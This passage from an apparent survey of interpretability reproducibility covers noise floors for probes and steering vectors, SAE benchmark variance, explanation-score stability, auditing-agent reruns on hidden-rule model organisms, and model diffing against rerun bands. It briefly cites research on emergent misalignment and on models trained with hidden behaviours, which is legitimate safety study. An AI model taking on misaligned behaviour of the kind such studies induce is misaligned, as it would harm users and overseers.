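The noise in probe weights matters when researchers compare a model before and after training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted probes to Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish true statements from false ones. They did this before and after inducing emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. They found a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the before and after probes and concluded that the training had substantially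 rotated the truth direction.

Whether a cosine of 0.58 is low depends on the noise floor, which here is how far the probe moves when only the training statements change. Refitted probes stayed close to the original after another kind of fine-tuning, which taught the model to play historical figures, and this supports reading 0.58 as a real change. Sturgeon and colleagues don't rely on the cosine for their main finding, that misalignment training raises the probe's truth scores for some false statements. The effect was as large or larger when they scored both models with the original probe.

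### How many examples a steering vector needs

For a difference of means, the expected agreement between samples is easy to derive. Suppose a researcher has $n$ pairs of activations, one with the behaviour and one without, and averages the $n$ differences. Write each difference as

$$d_i = s + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $s$ is the average difference over all possible pairs, which the researcher wants to estimate, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the deviation of pair $i$ from it. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of the deviations, added up over all dimensions, and let $T = \sigma^2/\|s\|^2$.

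The steering vector $v$ is the average of the $d_i$, so its expected squared length is $\|s\|^2 + \sigma^2/n$. A second vector $v'$ from separate pairs has independent errors, which cancel on average in the dot product and leave $v \cdot v' \approx \|s\|^2$. Dividing by the lengths gives

$$\cos(v, v') \approx \frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{1 + T/n}.$$

The approximation works well if the deviations are spread over many dimensions. The expected cosine is 0.5 with $n = T$ pairs, 0.9 with $9T$ pairs, and 0.99 with $99T$ pairs.

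Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this agreement for steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat. The thesis uses 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. Each question yields a pair of prompts, one ending with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't. For each set, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors computed from smaller samples of the same 500. For most sets, the average cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most cases.

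These cosines are higher than two independent samples would give, because the reference contains every pair in the smaller sample. The shared pairs have the same errors in both vectors. For a sample of $n$ pairs from a reference of $N$, the formula becomes

$$\cos(v_n, v_N) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + T/N}{1 + T/n}}.$$

Setting this to 0.90 with $n = 100$ and $N = 500$ gives $T \approx 31$, and two independent samples of 100 would then have a cosine of only $1/(1 + 0.31) = 0.76$. This figure and the table below are calculations from the formula, not measurements from the thesis. They assume the same $T$ of 31 throughout:

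| Pairs in the sample | Cosine with a 500-pair vector that contains the sample | Cosine between two independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 150 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 250 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the last row, the sample is the whole reference, so the comparison gives 1 regardless of the vector's quality. A test with two separate halves of the data would avoid this.

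*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering vectors fitted to 200 to 500 examples agree with a cosine above 0.99, while those fitted to 5 to 30 vary widely. With independent samples of 500, a cosine of 0.99 would require $T$ to be about 5 or less. The reported agreement may therefore come from behaviours with more consistent pairs, or from samples that overlapped.

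Overlap also raises the cosines in Mehrafarin and Konstas's comparison, where any two versions of a probe share three quarters of their training questions. For two samples of equal size that share a fraction $q$ of their examples, the expected cosine is

$$\frac{1 + qT/n}{1 + T/n}.$$

With $q = 0.75$, the class means' cosine of 0.99 corresponds to about 0.96 between independent samples. The probe weights' 0.82 to 0.84 would correspond to only 0.28 to 0.36, close to the 0.25 of the toxicity probes. The conversion is rough for weights, which are not simple averages, and it starts from the least similar pair of versions, so typical pairs should agree better. But it suggests that, between independent samples, weights agree far less well than class means, by a much wider margin than the difference between 0.82 and 0.99.

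### A stable direction that steers unreliably

A steering vector can be nearly the same across samples and still fail on many inputs. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from 250 examples for each of the same 36 behaviours and tested them on 500 other questions. They measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that shows the behaviour over the other one on each question, with and without steering. Steering raised this preference on average but lowered it on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on how the researchers wrote the training prompts. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

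A larger sample wouldn't solve this, because it makes the average more precise without making the examples more alike. Suppose the behaviour moves the activation one unit forward along some direction in 60% of pairs and one unit backward in the other 40%. The average shift is 0.2 units forward, and about 97% of samples of 100 pairs would give the correct sign, but steering forward would still be wrong for 40% of the inputs.

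$T$ connects the two problems. A single pair's difference has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+T}$ with the average direction, or 0.18 when $T = 31$. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours whose pairs align more closely with the steering vector are easier to steer and have fewer questions on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. In the thesis, the vectors for these behaviours also stabilise with fewer examples, as the formula predicts.

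Pairs disagree partly because a difference of means can blend several concepts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activation for general answers from the average for answers to biomedical questions. They steered Qwen2.5-7B with the result and asked another language model to name the main concept in each response. The concepts included immune signalling, mouse models and rising fuel consumption in heavy traffic.

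They then trained a 16-feature SAE on the differences between single activations. Steering with selected SAE features produced more uniform concepts than steering with the original vector, with an average similarity of 0.33 rather than 0.21 at one layer. The selection accounted for part of the improvement, since single differences that passed the same filter also did better than the original vector.

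### Different directions with similar effects

Two vectors for the same behaviour can also differ because the researchers wrote the prompts differently. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of training prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. Vectors from the same questions but different kinds of prompt had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the rest. The lowest cosines arise because the activation comes from the answer token when the prompt includes the answer, and otherwise from the token just before where the answer would go, where the model computes something different.

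The seven vectors have similar average effects, but they may work through different mechanisms or change different answers, just as two equally accurate probes may make different predictions. The similar effects are still evidence against treating any one of these vectors as the model's only direction for the behaviour. All seven are differences of means, so the result doesn't show how much optimized vectors depend on their starting point.

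Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested how much the choice of examples affects steering, including steering with optimized vectors. For each of 50 concepts, they built every intervention five times, each time from a different set of 24 example responses. They scored the steered responses from 0 to 2 on each of concept expression, relevance and fluency, and combined the scores so that a zero on any of them gives zero overall. For Gemma-2-2B, the table shows the average gain in overall score over the unsteered model and the average standard deviation across the five sets.

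| Method | Average gain | Spread across example sets |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means with shuffled labels (control) | −0.017 | 0.034 |
| Linear probe weights | 0.005 | 0.041 |
| Difference of means | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| SSV, a vector optimized on the example responses | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| A-PSR, learned directions whose strength varies by token | 0.628 | 0.119 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.785 | 0.000 |

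For the difference of means, the spread is larger than the average gain and only slightly larger than the control's spread. With 24 examples, the choice of examples therefore affects the result for a single concept more than steering does on average. The average gain may still be real, since it comes from 250 vectors and the control shows no gain.

A method can have a low spread just because its vectors have almost no effect, whichever sample they are fitted to, so the spread should be compared with the gain. A-PSR has the largest spread in the table, but that spread is only about a fifth of its gain. SSV's spread is nearly as large as its gain.

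The difference of means did considerably better with more data. With 144 examples per concept and a different set of test prompts, Yang and colleagues measured a gain of 0.219 from the difference of means on the same model, compared with 0.086 from linear probe weights. This fits Haufe's point, because the part of a probe that cancels noise helps prediction but has no obvious use in steering.

Yang and colleagues used the same training seed for all five sets, so the spread for SSV reflects only the choice of examples. To measure the effect of the starting point, researchers would have to optimize the vector from several random starts on the same 24 examples, then compare the directions and the steered responses separately.

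## Scoring the same autoencoder twice

Researchers often compare SAEs by benchmark scores instead of matching their features, for example to show that a new type of SAE is better than an old one. These scores also vary when the same SAE is evaluated again with a different seed. David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found this for SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE evaluations. It used five seeds per evaluation on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

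| Score | What it measures | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | Accuracy of a probe that sees only the five most informative features, over 113 tasks | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | The same with one feature and five datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% |
| RAVEL disentangle | Whether editing features changes one fact about a thing, such as a city's country, and leaves other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
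| Automatic interpretation | How well a language model predicts from a feature's description which texts activate it | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), top 10 | How much of a probe's reliance on a misleading cue disappears after switching off the 10 features most associated with the cue | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
| SCR, top 500 | The same with 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% |
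| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), top 10 | How much more one class's probe suffers than the other classes' probes after switching off the 10 features that matter most to it | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% |
| TPP, top 50 | The same with 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% |

Relative variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, ranges from 0.2% to 23% in Chanin's main results, but it is 39% for TPP at its usual setting of the top 10 features. TPP's relative variation is high partly because its scores are close to zero. For example, TPP with 50 features and SCR with 500 have nearly the same standard deviation, but the SCR mean is almost four times as large.

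RAVEL disentangle appears to be the average of two other RAVEL scores, cause (mean 0.676) and isolation (mean 0.736), since its mean is exactly halfway between theirs. Cause and isolation each have a standard deviation of nearly 0.02. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but disentangle's is 0.001. Runs with a higher cause score must therefore have had a lower isolation score, which kept disentangle steady.

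### The smallest reliable difference

Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs once each. If each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, the difference between them has a variance of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$. The scores of two equally good SAEs would then differ by more than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 2.77\sigma$ only 5% of the time.

Chanin doesn't know $\sigma$, however, and has only an estimate $s$ from five runs. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere from $0.6s$ to $2.9s$. The t-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with 2.78, so the smallest reliable difference is

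$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For TPP with 50 features, $s$ is 0.021 and the threshold is 0.083. Chanin also scored a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 features, on the same layer. Its mean was 0.138, compared with 0.094 for the larger SAE. That gap of 0.044 is below the threshold, so it would be inconclusive if it came from two single runs.

Averaging $S$ runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to

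$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}.$$

This gives $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five. Chanin prints 1.6 and 1.0, which don't match the formula. With five runs of each SAE and a pooled standard deviation of 0.023, the threshold is 0.034, so the gap of 0.044 is reliable after all.

A threshold from one SAE may not suit another. Chanin estimates that the standard deviation varies up to about twofold between SAEs, but for some scores the difference is far larger. For SCR with 500 features, the standard deviation is 0.007 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2, which gives thresholds of 0.03 and 0.24.

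### Four variants and three training seeds

The smallest reliable difference accounts only for noise in scoring. A researcher testing whether one training recipe is better than another also has to account for differences between SAEs trained with the same recipe.

Chanin tested this with Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the rest. Chanin compared four variants that differed only in how many of these partial dictionaries each training step used, from one to four. Each variant was trained with three seeds, and every SAE was scored at nine points during training. This gave 108 values for each of 34 metrics, and Chanin divided each metric's variance among the variants, the seeds and the points in training.

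Only seven metrics clearly separated the variants, meaning that differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance. Simulations of pure noise exceeded that threshold less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven are basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of live features. The other three are sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and RAVEL disentangle.

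Even seven may be too many, because the simulation treats all 108 values as independent, although each training run contributes nine of them. For RAVEL disentangle, the variants account for 25% of the variance and the seeds for 26%. Treating each training run as one observation gives a variance ratio of about 3, below the 4.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. Both sae-probes scores still pass this stricter test.

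On nine metrics, including SCR and TPP with 10 features, each training seed picked a different best variant. That sounds damning, but if the winners were random, three seeds would pick three different variants with a probability of

$$\frac{4 \times 3 \times 2}{4^3} = 0.375.$$

About 13 of the 34 metrics would then behave this way, so Chanin treats the nine as an illustration rather than separate evidence. The variants may also be about equally good by most standards, in which case a good metric should not separate them. But they differ in reconstruction error, which ranked them in the same order with every seed.

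The metrics agreed with each other more when the SAEs differed more. Chanin compared two Matryoshka SAEs with two BatchTopK SAEs, one of each type at each of two sparsity levels, and the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For the four Matryoshka variants, it was 0.08. Most published improvements to SAEs are small, so the 0.08 figure is more relevant to them.

### Why a repeatable score can be wrong

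Counting the features in a dictionary would give a perfectly repeatable score, but the count wouldn't measure whether they are the right features. To check the benchmark scores against known features, Chanin used artificial data, as Song and colleagues did for PW-MCC. Chanin built the data from 16,384 features, trained 35 SAEs on it with 4,096 features each, and calculated how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin then tested whether the benchmark scores ranked the SAEs in the same order.

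Sparse probing with 16 features did reasonably well. On tasks involving features that the SAEs had room to learn, its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of task. But nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest of these tasks, although their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score can't separate good SAEs from very good ones.

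TPP with 10 features had a correlation of −0.03. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 features but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 features, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE that Chanin had built from the true features. In a separate experiment on Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 features both fell as the SAEs trained. Chanin recommends abandoning both scores.

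In another test, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature fired on the same texts as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automatic interpretation gave the same results to within noise, because they use only the encoder. SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero, and RAVEL disentangle fell from 0.70 to 0.29. SCR is much noisier than the three encoder scores, but it detected damage that they can't detect no matter how many times they are repeated.

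The artificial data contains no text, so Chanin couldn't use it to check automatic interpretation or RAVEL. The results depend on how the data is generated. When Chanin changed how often the features fire or how much their strengths vary, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs.

### Explanation scores for single features

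Automatic interpretation scores look stable in Chanin's results because each one is an average over 1,000 features. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 features in every run, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002. If the errors of different features are independent, a single feature's score would have a standard deviation of about $0.002 \times \sqrt{1000} = 0.06$.

Scores for single features varied much more when van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed other parts of the procedure. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in most experiments, and changed one choice at a time:

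- the collection of texts (four options)
- the random draw of ten example texts from the 100 that activate the feature most (five draws)
- the language model that writes the explanation (two options)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

To measure how well the scores held up, they used the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

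where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the procedure changes. If the first is 0.03 and the second 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which researchers usually call good. Values below 0.5 count as poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when features differ even less than the noise would lead one to expect.

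These results are for Pythia-160M. In simulation, a language model uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature activates. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature, and in fuzzing it judges whether highlighted words fit the explanation. Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations occur on texts that express the described concept.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
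|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The ranking of features is almost entirely unstable across draws of examples, even though a new draw should make little difference. One feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across five draws while its explanations stayed nearly identical, so comparing the explanations would not have revealed the problem.

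Some of this instability affects all features at once. The average simulation score for Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. With about 240 features, independent draws should give nearly equal averages, so something that affects every feature must have changed between draws. A shift like this lowers this ICC even if the features keep their order. Here the order changed too. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as chance would predict, or less.

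An ICC can also be low because the features' scores hardly differ. In the same experiment, detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.06 across features, so even modest noise could change how the features rank.

Van der Ben and colleagues' main conclusion is that the choices in the scoring procedure together affect scores more than the type of SAE does. They compared standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. On Pythia-160M, SAE type accounted for at most 2% of the variance they attributed to the choices they studied. On Apertus-8B, its share reached 15% for detection and was 3% or less for the other scores.

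These shares depend on which options the researchers included. One of the four text collections is computer code, which some features rarely respond to, and a narrower choice of texts would have reduced the share due to text. The result matters most when comparing papers that used different procedures. Scoring two SAEs on the same texts with the same models removes much of this variation, but not the effect of the draw.

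Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the scoring with several draws and trusting it only if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top features overlap at least twice as much as chance. The second condition is weak because, with ten features chosen from 239, the average overlap by chance is 0.4 features, so sharing one feature would be enough to pass.

### Five runs of one interpretability agent

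Researchers increasingly let a language model carry out the whole investigation, which adds another source of variation. They test these agents on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, ran one agent five times on each of two models that use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. The agent received ten of the model's decisions and scores for how much each detail of the car mattered, then wrote the rule it inferred. A second language model used that rule to predict 90 further decisions.

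The first model's rule was to buy any car from 2010 or earlier. The agent found it in all five runs and every prediction was correct. The second model's rule combined fuel economy, interior and horsepower, and the agent never fully recovered it:

| Run | Rule that the agent reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depends on interior and price | 0.76 |
| 2 | Depends on interior, price and fuel economy | 0.87 |
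| 3 | Depends on interior, condition and drivetrain | 0.47 |
| 4 | Depends on fuel economy alone | 0.57 |
| 5 | Depends on interior and price | 0.77 |

The agent looks perfectly repeatable on the easy rule and erratic on the hard one, so we can't infer much about repeatability on difficult test cases from simple ones. Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to whether the rule is right, since the most accurate run relied partly on price, which is not in the true rule.

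The five accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.16. By the earlier formula, two agents run once each on this model would have to differ by 0.64 for the difference to be reliable, or by 0.24 with five runs each. Wang and colleagues run every agent five times on each model, drop the highest and lowest accuracy, and average the other three. They also compare agents across 80 models, which averages out much of the remaining noise, but an auditor investigating a single model can't do that.

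## Comparing a training effect with repeated training runs

Most of the reruns described so far repeated a tool, or its scoring, on an unchanged model. But many interpretability claims are about how a stage of training changed a model. The usual evidence for these claims comes from model diffing, which compares one model from before the training with one from after it. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference a second training run would reproduce. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Xupeng Chen and colleagues measure this by repeating the training.

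### A graph of features that are active together

The main experiments start from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and train it further to call software functions. The starting model is called the base. There are three kinds of further training:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers.
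- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers that the model generates itself.

To compare the resulting models, Chen and colleagues ran 500 ordinary texts through each one and took the activations of the last token at layers 14 and 22. Two existing SAEs, both trained only on the base, turned these activations into features. The co-activation graph has an edge from feature $i$ at layer 14 to feature $j$ at layer 22 with the weight

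$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_x z_i(x)\,z'_j(x),$$

where $z_i(x)$ and $z'_j(x)$ are the strengths of the two features on text $x$. Only the 2,000 largest products from each text count, and the graph keeps the 10,000 heaviest edges. A heavy edge means that two features tend to be strong on the same texts. It doesn't show that one causes the other.

Every model's activations go through the same two SAEs, so edges can be matched by name across graphs, and randomness in SAE training can't create a difference between models. This works only if the SAEs still fit the models after training. They do here, leaving about 5.9% of the variance unexplained in each of the base, SFT and GRPO models.

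The distance between two graphs, called displacement, is one minus the Jaccard index of their edges. If each graph has 10,000 edges, a displacement of 0.06 means that about 309 edges in each graph are missing from the other.

### The rerun band

The rerun band is the range of distances between models trained with the same recipe and different seeds. A training effect exceeds this band if the base model is further from the trained models than they are from each other.

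| Training | Runs | Distance between two reruns | Distance from the base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 (with one earlier run) |
| SFT on Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
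| GRPO | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT changed roughly 300 of the 10,000 edges, and two SFT runs differ from each other in about 175 to 195. Many of the changes found by comparing a single run with the base would therefore not appear in another run, but the overall effect is still well above the variation between runs. Most SFT runs here used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the distances were much larger (0.308 to 0.319 from the base, 0.095 to 0.126 between reruns), and the effect again clearly exceeded the variation between runs.

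DPO's distance from the base model is at the edge of its band and barely grows when training is five times as long, so whether a given run falls just inside or just outside is mostly luck. The DPO runs in the table share one data order, which makes their band narrower than it should be. When each run had a new data order, none of four 29-step runs fell outside the band.

The effect of GRPO training falls within its band of run-to-run variation. That band is wider than it would be if only the seeds differed, because the five runs trained for different numbers of steps and one used a different reward.

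### Why more pairs don't give stronger evidence

The SFT model under study is 17.8 standard deviations further from the base than two reruns typically are from each other. That standard deviation comes from six distances among only four runs, and Chen and colleagues prove that a noise band built this way can support only a modest p-value, however large the effect. The result is therefore not the overwhelming evidence it would be under a normal distribution.

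Their null hypothesis is that training changes the graph no more than repeating the training does. Formally, the base and the $k$ trained models are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change any probability. A model is the odd one out if its similarity to each other model is lower than the similarity between any two of the others. The base is outside the band for all $k$ runs exactly when it is the odd one out.

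Two models can't both be the odd one out. Suppose $a$ and $c$ were, and let $g$ be any third model. Since $a$ is the odd one out, $a$ and $g$ must be less similar than $c$ and $g$. Since $c$ is too, $c$ and $g$ must be less similar than $a$ and $g$, which is a contradiction. So at most one of the $k+1$ models is the odd one out, and under exchangeability each has the same chance. The probability that it is the base is therefore

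$$p \leq \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

The bound depends on the number of runs, $k$, and not on the number of pairs or the size of the gap. With four runs, it is 1/5 = 0.20. Reaching 0.05 requires $k + 1 \geq 20$, or at least 19 runs, all of them outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs. All 20 were between 0.0571 and 0.0635 from the base, and no two were more than 0.0390 apart, which gives $p \leq 1/21 = 0.048$. The 190 pairs among these runs do not lower the bound to 1/191.

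The bound is usually worse for public models. Tulu 3, an openly documented training pipeline for Llama-3.1-8B, provides one model after SFT, one after DPO and two after reinforcement learning. The last two give a rough band, but $p$ can't fall below $1/3$ with only two runs, and these two were also trained with different algorithms.

Comparing two recipes with each other is cheaper. After 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base than all four DPO runs. If the recipe made no difference, the eight distances would separate this cleanly, in either direction, with a probability of at most

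$$\frac{2 \times 4! \times 4!}{8!} = \frac{1}{35} \approx 0.029.$$

This calculation treats the base model as a fixed reference point, so the base doesn't have to resemble a trained run. But it measures something different, and the SFT recipe used a learning rate ten times that of the DPO recipe. The result therefore doesn't show that imitation itself changes a model more than preference training does.

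The bound limits what we can prove from the order of the distances without further assumptions. The large gap and its replication on Llama are still good reasons to believe the SFT effect is real, but neither gives an exact p-value.

### Whether the base counts as one more run

Chen and colleagues doubt their null hypothesis of exchangeability, which they call "a modelling choice", because every run starts from the base.

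In the first picture, runs spread out from the base. Training adds a displacement $s$ that all runs share and a displacement $n$ that affects different edges in each run. The base is then about $s + n$ from each run, while two runs are about $2n$ apart. With no shared effect, the base would be only half as far from the runs as they are from each other, so it would not be exchangeable with them. The base falls outside the band only when $s$ is larger than $n$, so the test misses any smaller shared effect.

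After 29 steps of DPO, the runs are on average 0.0329 from the base model and 0.0323 from each other. Under this decomposition, the run-specific part $n$ is 0.016 and the shared part $s$ is 0.017, so about half of DPO's displacement would be the same in every run, even though only one of the four runs is outside the band.

Alternatively, many edges may be nearly tied at the 10,000-edge cut-off, so that any small disturbance changes which ones are included. The base's graph would then be as far from the runs' graphs as they are from each other, even if training had no shared effect, and exchangeability would be a reasonable assumption.

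An unplanned comparison in the study supports this second explanation. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the base model's graph on a different type of graphics processor, and it moved by 0.0367, about the distance between two training runs, even though the model, the texts and the SAEs were unchanged. The flat DPO distances also fit this explanation, since near-ties would reshuffle about as much after 12 steps as after 60.

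A result inside the run-to-run band can occur whether or not training had an effect shared across runs, so it is a non-detection. Showing that the effect is negligible would require deciding in advance how small counts as negligible, then collecting enough runs to rule out anything larger.

GRPO clearly changed the model, raising accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%, yet none of its runs left the band. The graphs come from ordinary text, which may be why. When Chen and colleagues built them from function-calling prompts instead, the reruns varied about 25 times as much and even SFT no longer stood out. Whether a run falls outside the band also depends on the measure used. Of the four DPO runs at 29 steps, one is outside by edge overlap, three by the change in average feature strengths and none by CKA.

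### False findings and the controls that exposed them

Building graphs on different types of processor had already produced a false finding. In the first version of the study, the base model's graph came from one type of processor and most of the trained models' graphs came from others. The number of DPO runs outside the band rose from zero after 12 steps to two after 29 and four after 60, which looked like an effect that grew with training. With every graph built on the same type of processor, the counts were three, one and three, and Chen and colleagues withdrew the claim. Rounding probably caused the discrepancy, as in Khatri's probe experiments. Graphs rebuilt on their original type of processor matched exactly.

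Training was not exactly repeatable either. Two DPO runs with the same seed on the same machine agreed for five steps and then diverged, so fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same model.

Looking only at the trained model would have led to another false finding. In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1% of active layer-22 features receive 42.9% of the total edge weight. The figure for the base model is 42.7%, so the concentration was there before the training. Chen and colleagues call this comparison with the base a matched-base control. Without it, a researcher might attribute the concentration to reinforcement learning, because it is far above the 33% or so that results from shuffling the weights among the edges. Shuffling tests only whether the pattern is random, so it can't show whether the pattern existed before training.

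An early draft also reported that concentration increased with model size, from 51% to 84%. The 51% came from a different, much smaller model, and the two percentages had different denominators. Using the top 1% of the whole dictionary for both models still gave an increase, from 71% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 84% in the 8-billion-parameter model. But the larger model's dictionary is twice as wide, so its top 1% contains 655 features instead of 328. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that doesn't depend on dictionary width, was 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one.

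Chen and colleagues also replaced the SAE with random directions, keeping the number of features and the sparsity the same. With random directions, SFT stood out just as clearly from a band of GRPO runs (16.4 standard deviations, compared with 15.9 for the trained SAE). Detecting the change therefore doesn't require meaningful features, so it isn't evidence that the SAE's features are the right ones.

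### A changed graph without a changed mechanism

Of the 138 edges present in the base model and all the GRPO models but missing from the SFT model, 86 lead to a single layer-22 feature, which responds to numbers, whitespace and markup. Many of them start at features for function words and boilerplate text. SFT might have taught the model to attend less to boilerplate.

To check this, Chen and colleagues switched off those layer-14 features. The layer-22 feature became 4.9% stronger in the base model and 5.7% stronger in the SFT model. So the layer-14 features suppress it, although a co-activation edge can only be positive. Their causal influence was no weaker after SFT, even though their edges had dropped out of the graph.

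A larger test covered all the layer-14 features whose edges appear in only one of the two graphs. Let $F_{SFT}$ be the features with edges found only in the SFT graph, and $F_{base}$ those with edges found only in the base's graph. Chen and colleagues replaced each set's contribution to the activation with its contribution on another text, and measured the change $\Delta$ in the model's output over 4,816 new texts. If SFT had made the model rely more on $F_{SFT}$, the following difference would be positive:

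$$[\Delta_{SFT}(F_{SFT}) - \Delta_{SFT}(F_{base})] - [\Delta_{base}(F_{SFT}) - \Delta_{base}(F_{base})]$$

Replacing the features in $F_{SFT}$ changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much on average as replacing random features that fire equally often (3.5 times by the median). But these features also mattered in the base model, and the difference was slightly negative, at −0.016 with 10,000 edges and −0.027 with 5,000. With 2,000 edges, $F_{base}$ had less effect than random features, so the comparison wasn't usable. Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT displaces the graph reproducibly, but they do not claim that it changed the mechanism. Similarly, many edges differed between Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits, while the circuits' function stayed nearly the same.

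### A new dictionary for each model

Using one SAE for every model avoids the noise of SAE training but could miss features that the original model lacks. Some researchers therefore train a new SAE on each model, which brings that noise back.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) makes this comparison for language models before and after pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. It includes the right kind of control, a comparison of SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. In that control, only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Between the original and lightly pruned models, 50% to 80% matched, which the paper describes as 18 to 29 times the floor.

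Something other than the models must explain the extra matches, because a pruned model can't share more features with the original than the original shares with itself. The comparisons between models use seed 0 throughout, so their SAEs probably started from the same weights, as the archetypal SAEs did. The SAEs compared within the original model started from different weights, so the ratio of the two figures doesn't measure how many features survive pruning. A fair comparison would use different SAE seeds both within a model and between models.

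### Models trained from different initial weights

Fine-tuned models inherit the base model's coordinates, but models trained from scratch with different seeds need not share any. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied how this affects SAEs, using a tiny transformer trained to track nested brackets and nine public versions of Pythia-70M trained with different seeds.

McCann reports that SAE decoder directions match across seeds "at 98%", which is the share of features in the tiny model whose best match has a cosine above 0.5. This cut-off is looser than the usual 0.7. McCann compares the result with cosines in the high 0.9s in earlier work, but the average cosine of the best matches is 0.89 in the tiny model and 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers of Pythia.

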